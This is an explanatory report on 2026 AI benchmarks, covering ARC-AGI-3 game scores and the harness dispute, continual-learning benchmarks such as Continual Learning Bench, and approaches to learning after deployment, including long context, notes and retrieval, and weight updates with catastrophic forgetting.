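The much lower rates of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 could have come from knowledge, caution or both. How many questions a model declines matters for the forecast, because a company could probably get below 5% by making its model decline more of them, whereas a model that answered nearly everything would need to know about 95% of some very obscure facts.

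OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears to measure false claims a model makes about its own capabilities, such as saying it can do something it can't, so the low rate may not count as a pass. OpenAI's announcement includes no SimpleQA score for Astra. The forecast for hallucination therefore still rests mainly on the Claude results from 2025, which make the forecast plausible but do not show that anyone has closed the gap.

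Learning after release would probably improve this score only slightly, because a user who corrects a wrong birthday fixes one fact, and most SimpleQA questions are about things few users mention. The gains in hearing and computer use came from new models, better encoders and a faster harness, none of which required a model to learn from its users.

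## Reasoning in unfamiliar games: the ARC-AGI-3 results

Khoja and Hiscott thought GPT-5 probably lost points for on-the-spot reasoning because of poor vision. The ARC-AGI tests offer a way to check that explanation. They use coloured grids, so a model that fails may have misread the grid, or read it correctly and missed the rule. In 2026 the best score on the newest of these tests rose from below 1% to 99.9% in under six months, partly because models were allowed to retain more of what they had already worked out.

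### From puzzles to games

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize foundation, introduced the first test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one task, and people need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%.

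The foundation suspects that high scores on these two tests overstate how well models reason. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the public and private tasks are so similar that a developer could generate millions more like them and train a model on those. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in a grid to the colours that ARC uses, even though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

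ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The games leave out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and players need only basic ideas such as shape, symmetry and gravity.

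ARC Prize says the games test four abilities. Exploration is trying actions to get information, and modelling is turning the results into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting is working out what counts as winning. Planning and execution is finding a series of moves that reaches the goal and changing it when something unexpected happens. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

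ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The foundation published 25, tests commercial models on 55 that it calls semi-private, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The unpublished games are harder and mostly work differently, which limits how much a developer can gain by practising on the public ones.

### How the scoring works

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that "humans can solve 100% of the games" therefore means only that some people solved each game.

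The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and thinking between actions is free. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. If the baseline is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is:

(h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus that can offset a slow level in the same game, but no game can score above 100%.

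By this measure, a score of 100% is well above the human average. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A person who finished every level but took 44% more actions than the baseline would get that score.

### The scores in 2026

At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 set a record in June with 1.5%. The table shows later progress on the semi-private games, based on Faisal's report, ARC Prize's *Results* and ARC Prize's article on Astra. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves during a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and summarises long histories.

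| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 5 scored 30.2% but might have done better at a higher reasoning setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only one setting, below the maximum. Not all models have made similar progress. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, and in October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42%.

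### What a model could remember during a game

Both columns of the table use the same weights, so the difference between them must come from the harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when it investigated why Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple games.

In the harness ARC Prize used at the time, Sol received the current grid as text, reasoned about it privately, and replied with an action and sometimes a brief note. The harness carried out the action, kept the reply and discarded the private reasoning. On the next turn, Sol could see its past moves and notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 40 screens, while one level of a public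 game takes about 50 actions.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so on turn 30 the model still has its reasoning for the move it made on turn 12. The second, compaction, summarises the conversation when it gets too long, and the model continues from the summary instead of losing the beginning.

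With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed.

ARC Prize's own tests of Astra come closer to a controlled experiment because the foundation ran both harnesses on the same games at several levels of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

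| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, probably because much of the extra reasoning in the standard runs went to rediscovering things the model had already worked out. The costs fit this explanation, since a model that loses track of a game takes more actions to finish it. At medium effort, the standard run cost $48,090 and the adapter run cost $19,285.

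So some of Astra's apparent weakness in reasoning was weak memory within a task. It could find the games' rules and plan with them, but under the standard harness it often couldn't build on what it had found.

Some of the drop may occur because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it also puts them in an unfamiliar situation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, so a good part of the adapter's benefit probably comes from keeping a fuller history of the game.

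Memory doesn't explain the whole rise in scores either, because whatever OpenAI changed in training mattered at least as much as the harness. Between July and September, the best standard-harness score from an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Astra without the two settings also scored higher on the harder semi-private games than Sol did with them on the easier public games.

None of this learning lasts across tasks. ARC Prize describes carrying a lesson from one level to the next as continual learning, but the median human attempt at a whole game took 7.4 minutes, and the notes last only for that game. A model that scores 100% could still start its fortieth game remembering nothing from the first thirty-nine. The result therefore doesn't show progress on long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

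However, compaction can lose details with each summary, such as why a fix failed. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness, and Patel ran into it with Claude Code. OpenAI therefore introduced a different method with Astra for its programming agent, Codex. The model keeps notes and can search its earlier context windows for anything the notes missed.

### Harnesses built for the games

Other teams got even larger gains by designing software around the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. These figures are somewhat generous, because when a game scored below 80, the team replayed it with a stronger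 model or setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

Results like these are harder to interpret than those from OpenAI's two settings, because the designers may have built some of their own understanding of the games into the harness. ARC Prize found a clear example of this before launch, when it took a harness that a Duke University team had built using three public games and tested it on others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

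The foundation's 2026 competition gives better evidence that good record-keeping can carry over to new games, because the entries had to play games their designers had never seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files that survive when the context window fills up. The system ran offline on a single graphics card with a compressed open model and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

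In 2024, competition entries using test-time training reached 53.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the 2025 winner on ARC-AGI-2 used it too. By contrast, Frieder's agents do no training on the test games and keep everything they learn while playing in their context and files. For a task that lasts a few hundred moves, written notes seem to be enough. Frieder also credits many other design and training choices, so the score can't be attributed to the files alone.

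### Perception, reasoning or memory

Khoja and Hiscott's explanation fits these games poorly because the models received each grid as text, without using a visual encoder. That doesn't rule out perception problems. A person sees a red square at a glance, whereas a model reading the grid row by row has to notice that cells 64 places apart in the text belong to the same object. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor partly because it read the screen as objects and systems, though it still committed to a wrong sub-goal.

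The foundation had already argued from the Duke result that perception was not the limit, since the same model could win once it had the right strategy. That argument is incomplete because the Duke harness let the model run code on past grids, which may have helped it interpret them. Astra's score is stronger evidence because Astra reached 99.9% from the same kind of text, with only its memory of the game changed.

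ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews recordings of 160 attempts by these two earlier models, which had each scored below 0.5%. In the most common failure, a model saw correctly what an action did but didn't turn this into a rule for the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. But it never worked out that it should rotate the container before dipping it to copy the target picture.

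The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Winning a level could also reinforce an error. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions using a wrong rule for what clicking did, which happened to work there. It kept using that rule in the second level and failed.

The foundation took these to be failures of reasoning, and the painting example probably was one, since only six moves had passed. OpenAI's July result suggests that others may have had a different cause. In a game about mirrored movement, Opus discovered a new rule on move 227 but then turned to rules that didn't exist. If the harness discarded its reasoning after each move, as it did with Sol, Opus may have lost the discovery.

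Khoja and Hiscott were therefore probably wrong about the cause, at least in these games, but their forecast that business-as-usual engineering would be enough has held up well. New models with better record-keeping closed most of the gap in these games without learning anything that lasted beyond a game. These results don't show whether Astra would earn the 3 points GPT-5 missed, because ARC-AGI-3 is not on the scorecard. One of those points is for coping when a rule changes without warning, which these games don't test because their rules stay fixed.

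### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize launched the test with a policy of using no special harness for official scores, arguing that a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding". This policy was hard to apply to OpenAI's two settings because nobody had designed them for the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every developer using a company's models can turn on. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. Since September the foundation has published both kinds of score.

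OpenAI was less careful in its announcement of Astra. The results table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and mentioned the change of harness only in a footnote. TNW, which had repeated the comparison in its own coverage, points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five metrics had also changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

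The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that journalists received before the launch to 99.9%. ARC Prize's table includes both scores, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI's policy of reporting the best result at any effort explains the change. The comparison between harnesses doesn't depend on OpenAI's figures, because ARC Prize did the testing.

### Reactions to GPT-6 Astra

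Brockman presented Astra as the start of a "new era of artificial general intelligence", as quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge. ARC Prize, whose test supplied one of the most striking numbers, declined to go that far. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in a quotation for OpenAI's launch that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, but he wrote in his own article that the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI". He explains that the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

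Chollet was surprised by the speed. When the test came out, he had guessed that a leading model would need about a year to master it, depending on how hard companies aimed at it, but it took about half that time. The companies' focus matters because they can train models on any number of invented games, and outsiders can't tell how much of that training Astra had. Because the test games are unpublished, Astra probably hadn't memorised solutions, but it may have had long practice at this kind of game.

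Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed and calls the result "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit rules and facts that a system can manipulate. Astra wrote such models for itself, recording the rules of each game in its own compressed shorthand, with details such as the direction of a hub and the lengths of the parts attached to it.

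Marcus thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and nobody outside OpenAI knows enough about how Astra works to answer it. He expects Astra to perform best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether he is right, because a computer can check the answer in all of its games. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal says it will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

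## Whether agents improve with experience: Continual Learning Bench

ARC-AGI-3 tests what a model can work out within one game. Patel complained that the models he used did not improve from one transcript to the next. To measure that kind of improvement, a tester has to give a system a sequence of related jobs and check whether doing the early ones helps with the later ones.

### Why an ordinary benchmark can't show learning

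Testers usually ask a model each benchmark question in a fresh conversation and average the results, so nothing the model learns on one question can help it with the next. Scoring the sales assistant this way would not show whether Monday's correction had improved Friday's report.

Asking the questions one after another in the same conversation doesn't solve the problem, as Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explains in an August 2026 talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). The problems in a mathematics competition have no shared structure, so solving the first helps little with the second, and a model whose score stays flat may still be able to learn. Many memory tests also fall short because they check only whether a system can recall something from a long conversation, not whether remembering it improves the system's work.

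*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has 301 problems in six sequences. Each sequence has a hidden structure that a system can discover as it works but could not have learned in training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that early problems should help with later ones.

| Sequence | Problems | What a system can discover |
|---|---|---|
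| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels transmitters use, including transmitters that have gone quiet |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Where things are in two code repositories and how to run their tests |
| Disease studies | 20 | Which traits predict survival, across five studies that record different things |
| Database questions | 40 | What obscurely named tables and columns contain |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent |
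| Furniture sales | 12 | How fast sales grow and how they respond to price |

### Gain, and one sequence worked through

Each system goes through a sequence with its memory intact, and separately with its memory wiped after every problem. Gain is the difference:

gain = reward with memory − reward without memory

The system and the problems are the same in both cases, so a clever model gets no credit for being clever from the start.

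In the database sequence, the system answers questions about Amazon product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries on each. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. One question is how many purchases in the electronics section were verified. A system that has already found the right table, g2_reviews, and column, vrf, can answer with a single query. A system without memory first needs two or three queries to find them again.

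Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 out of 40 on this sequence with memory and 8.20 without, a gain of 13.85. The six sequences use different scales, so Asawa and colleagues divide each gain by the most the system could have gained:

(22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20) = 13.85 / 31.80 ≈ 44%

The maximum of 40 is unrealistic because it requires answering every question correctly with no queries. Even someone who knew the database perfectly would have to look up the number of verified purchases. If the maximum allowed one query per question, it would be 37.3 and the gain would be 48%. The bug-fixing maximum requires solving every issue in one step, and the sales maximum requires perfect forecasts. Percentages on this benchmark are therefore low partly because the maximums are impossible to reach, and there are no human scores yet to show what a good score would be.

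Gain can also make a system that starts badly look better than it is. In the disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest reward of the 12 systems but the highest gain, because it had done so poorly without memory. For this reason, Asawa and colleagues also report reward and cost.

### Keeping everything against choosing what to keep

Continual Learning Bench compares several memory methods, the simplest of which keeps the full history in the context window. In the notepad method, the model maintains its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, while ACE updates a playbook after each problem. The programming agents Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and summarise it as it grows.

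The table gives averages over the six sequences. A reward of 0% equals that of GPT-5.4 without memory, so a system with a negative reward did worse with memory than GPT-5.4 did without it. The cost is for one run through all six sequences.

| Memory method | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
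| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13 |
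| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15 |

No dedicated memory system was clearly better than keeping the full history. That is a safer conclusion than the one Asawa and colleagues draw, which is that full history beats such systems. Their evidence is clearest for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. The notepad also did worse than full history with Sonnet and GPT-5.4, though not with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full history for the same money, and the difference in their rewards is well within the margin of error. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has slightly different figures and shows a larger gain for Mem0, at 22.4% against 18.9%.

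Keeping the full history is also easier when sequences are short, and the longest one in the benchmark has 120 poker hands. Asawa himself wonders whether full history would still do well over hundreds or thousands of problems.

The averages hide large differences between sequences. Calculated from the paper's results, the top system's gain was 71% on furniture sales, between 23% and 25% on radio monitoring, bug fixing and database questions, 7% on disease studies and 3% on poker. Much of the sales gain probably comes from having more data rather than from learning to forecast better. The fictional retailer deletes its old sales records every year, but a system with memory can save them in its workspace. By the fourth year, that system can fit its forecasts to several years of data, while a system whose memory is wiped has one year from one shop.

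### How memory goes wrong

In the sales sequence, one system also overreacted to its latest result. After one round of feedback, it treated its forecasts for New York as too high and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year for one bed frame until 2039. After the next round, it treated its forecasts as too low and raised the one for 2039 to 499. Asawa remarks that a person would choose something in the middle.

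In the disease studies, one system failed to use evidence from earlier datasets. By the fifteenth study, it had seen data on family history, cognitive tests and a protein level. The new dataset lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups, so the system needed the earlier evidence to estimate their survival. It dismissed these groups as "cohort definitions from a different study schema that don't apply here" and gave all 28 the same figures. This sequence of studies is unusually hard. Systems get no scores between studies, and none of the 12 systems learned much from it. Experts judged the structure learnable, but nobody has yet shown that a person can learn it under the same conditions.

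Systems also often kept relying on early conclusions that were no longer true, even though the testers told them when their answers were wrong. Halfway through the database questions, the testers change the database and tell the system that it has changed. For example, they add a column of new electronics prices and leave the old column in place. Asawa suspects that notes can make a model less likely to revise its conclusions, because it may rely on what it has already written, but this is only his intuition.

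Memory can even make a system perform worse. Five of the 12 systems did worse at poker with memory than without it. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it kept its memory and 317 when the testers wiped its memory after every hand. The testers ran each system without memory only once, so some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain Sonnet's drop of nearly two thirds.

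This can happen when a system applies a good lesson where it doesn't fit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested a stored rule for repairing answers. The rule improved overall performance when the system retrieved it only for the kind of task it came from, but caused losses when retrieved for every task. The sales assistant would make the same mistake if it applied the April rule to a customer whose financial year starts in January.

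### Controlling how the tasks are related

If a system gains nothing from a sequence of tasks, its memory may be bad, or the early tasks may have contained nothing useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by using two kinds of sequence. In a controlled sequence, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, as when a program needs a function that the agent has already written. In a naive sequence, opportunities for reuse aren't guaranteed. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning.

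Different memory designs got similar results on naive sequences, but controlled sequences showed clearer differences in plasticity, the ability to learn something new and use it. A tester using only naive sequences could easily have concluded that the choice of design doesn't matter. This supports Asawa's warning against chaining unrelated questions together.

An agent also needs to keep what it learned earlier (stability) and apply it to tasks outside the sequence (generalisation). Shu and colleagues therefore score agents on a first pass through the tasks, a second pass and a held-out set. On held-out tasks, gains were often small and memory sometimes lowered performance.

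Asawa and colleagues divide their gains similarly but don't measure generalisation separately. They count gain on the first problem after a change in conditions as stability, since only old knowledge can help there, and gain on the problems that follow as plasticity. ACE and full history with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability. This part of the analysis uses very few problems, though. The database sequence changes only once, so only question 21 tests whether knowledge survived.

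### Results for newer models

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the original 12 systems, none of which used a model newer than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Nobody has posted a score for Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, so evidence on later models has to come from other tests.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 120 jobs from 89 professions. Each job has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. With feedback and one chance to revise after a failure, Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 47.7% of the assignments, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2%. These figures measure how much work the agents completed rather than how much they improved, so they reflect both learning and existing ability. An agent that fails the first assignment also loses the other four, however well it might have learned from them.

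Epoch AI, a research group, has better evidence on whether agents improve over time. Its agents repeatedly play the opening section of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over up to 30 playthroughs, even though they could take notes. They took needless damage throughout and tried few of the available decks. An expert achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than any of the models.

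Epoch AI then introduced a measure much like gain. It is an agent's better score from the last two of ten playthroughs, minus its better score when it has only two playthroughs and no practice. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, this difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero for July's models. By October, Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit in July had found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI says that more capable models now take better notes.

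The results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that the model scored perfectly on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI has since banned it because it let players bypass most of the tactics. A perfect score also doesn't by itself show improvement, since a model that spots the card on its first playthrough has learned little from the other nine.

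### Months of work, practised skill and changed weights

These tests cover much less experience than an employee's first year on the job, which contains far more than 120 problems. Most sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* have only tens of problems, because longer ones cost more to run and are harder to check. Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take a person 20 to 40 hours, about a working week at most. *MetaClaw* (2026) has 934 questions and rules that change with user feedback, but it simulates only 44 workdays, or about two months of work. Epoch AI dropped its 18-playthrough runs after finding that the extra practice made little difference, so longer tests might not reveal more learning by current agents.

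Much of what helps a system on these tests is also knowledge it could write down, such as the name of a table. Patel's editors improved at something harder to record, and the top system gained least in poker, where a player has to turn observations about an opponent into better bets. *ContinualSkillBench* tests skill more directly, with 100 linked subtasks of increasing difficulty in each of five fields. Working through them in order generally helped, but by amounts that varied widely between models and fields.

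None of the systems that Asawa or Shu and their colleagues tested changed its weights, so the good results for full history are not evidence against learning through weight updates. *Continual Learning Bench* allows such updates, but Asawa says that the team was short of GPUs and that few existing systems that update their weights would cope with realistic tasks. He still expects these systems to do best in the long run, after a year or two of easy improvements to memory outside the weights.

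### What the gains mean for the zero in 2025

A system can gain 25% and still score zero for long-term memory storage, because the scorecard's storage tests start a new session and rule out external tools. A system that relies on its full history loses that history when the session ends, and the notepad, Mem0 and ACE all depend on an external store. None of these gains would therefore raise the storage score of GPT-5 or its successors.

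The gains are evidence against taking "amnesia" to mean that a released system can't benefit from experience, since systems with fixed weights already do, at least over tens of problems. Epoch AI's results also suggest that ordinary progress can improve this ability, because the improvement between July and October came from newer models that could still only summarise and take notes. That is closer to what Greenblatt and Lambert expected than to a single breakthrough.

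But the failures are a problem for both views, because many of them were not caused by poor storage. In the disease studies, the system had already received the evidence it needed but treated it as inapplicable. Even a perfect memory would not have made the system more likely to use that evidence.

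## Three ways for a model to learn after release

Many of the systems tested on *Continual Learning Bench* improved with practice just by keeping their experience in the context window or in notes. Both methods already exist, so the remaining advance is small if either also works over months. If the weights have to change, the advance needed is probably larger, because researchers have mostly tried updating weights on small models and for short periods.

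### Longer context

Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each token it reads, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the KV cache. The key works like a label, and the value holds the content. When the next token arrives, the model compares it with every stored key and mixes in the values of the closest matches.

The work for each new token therefore grows with the amount of text before it, and the work of reading a whole text grows with the square of its length. Reading 8,000 tokens takes about 32 million comparisons, and reading 128,000 takes about 8.2 billion, which is 256 times the work for 16 times the text. A large model repeats these comparisons in dozens of layers. Long texts also need a lot of memory. If a model stores 100 kilobytes per token, a million tokens fill 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia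 H100 chip, and each user needs a separate cache.

A developer can save both by letting the model look back over only the last few thousand tokens, but the model then loses most of what came before. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) hid a long random code in a text of 128,000 tokens and asked models with 3 billion weights to find it. A model with full attention succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 5% for one with a window of 8,000 tokens.

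Compaction, which OpenAI used in the ARC games, makes room by replacing older text with a summary. Each repetition is another chance to lose a detail. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the reason for some decision, the chance that the reason survives ten summaries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A model that recognises the reason as important will do better, but it has to do so before anyone asks about the decision.

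Dario Amodei thinks in-context learning could provide most of the learning a model needs after release. In February 2026 he told Patel that training gives a model much broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning adds something like human learning on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term". He estimated that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He said training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for large numbers of AI systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners.

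Amodei's main evidence is programming. He said that the model's unfamiliarity with a codebase is not one of Claude Code users' main complaints, because the model reads the code into its context. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete written record and that few other jobs have one. Amodei said this supported his view, because where such a record exists, reading it replaces the six months a new programmer would need.

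Patel also pointed out that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed roughly that long for two years, and that people find models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers have to train on longer texts and find enough memory to serve them, and quality may drop when a company serves longer contexts than it trained on.

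That engineering still has far to go. Suppose a worker meets 30,000 tokens of relevant text a day. Over six months, or 125 working days, that comes to 3.75 million tokens, and reading them with full attention takes over 850 times as many comparisons as reading 128,000. For a job done in text, that is a lot of computation but conceivable. At the rate Hassabis gave for live video, a single working day would take 24 million tokens.

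Amodei said he wasn't sure of his claim, and he saw a good chance that Anthropic would solve learning on the job in a single model within a year or two. In another interview that month, with the columnist Ross Douthat, he doubted that continual learning was needed at all and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI safe. Khoja and Hiscott had quoted him as evidence that a breakthrough was coming, but on his 2026 view AGI might not need one.

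### Written notes and retrieval

Notes take up far less room than a full history. The harness can store whole conversations, single facts such as the April rule, or instructions for a recurring job. A short file can go into every conversation. A larger store needs a search, and the usual method turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the user's request, and scores how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

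score = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the list for the request and m is the list for the note. The software puts the highest-scoring notes into the context window, and the model reads them along with the request.

Retrieval can fail even if the store is perfect. "The usual report for Leeds, please" has little in common with "financial year starts in April", so the search may miss the one note that matters. The model also loses information earlier, when it decides what to write down. The manager may have mentioned in passing that the tax office requires the April date. If the model leaves that out, it can't later work out that the payroll report needs the same treatment.

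The main laboratories' products already work this way. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, it looks the information up and its weights stay the same, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. OpenAI's Codex keeps notes and Anthropic's Claude Code keeps summaries, also without changing the weights. One advantage of such a store is that the operator can delete a document that causes harm, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, a task the Initiative compares to brain surgery.

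Today's models may take poor notes partly because developers haven't trained them enough to do it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes passing a model's notes to later tasks and rewarding the model for how well those tasks go. Some of the tasks would be unrelated to the notes, so that the model learns when to ignore them, and a penalty on length would keep the notes from outgrowing the context window. The author had not yet tried this and saw some risk that it would lead models to write notes too dense for people to read.

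### Why new training damages old abilities

Changing the weights would avoid the search, since the model would carry the April rule into every conversation. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which a toy network with two weights can show. The network multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Its old task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does with both weights at 1. Its new task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0.

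Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (answer − target) × input

With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step on the new task raises w₁ from 1 to 2. It doesn't change w₂, because the second input is 0.

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | New task (target 3) | Old task (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
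| Before training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One step on the new task | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two steps on the new task | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Many steps on the new task | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Many steps on both tasks | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

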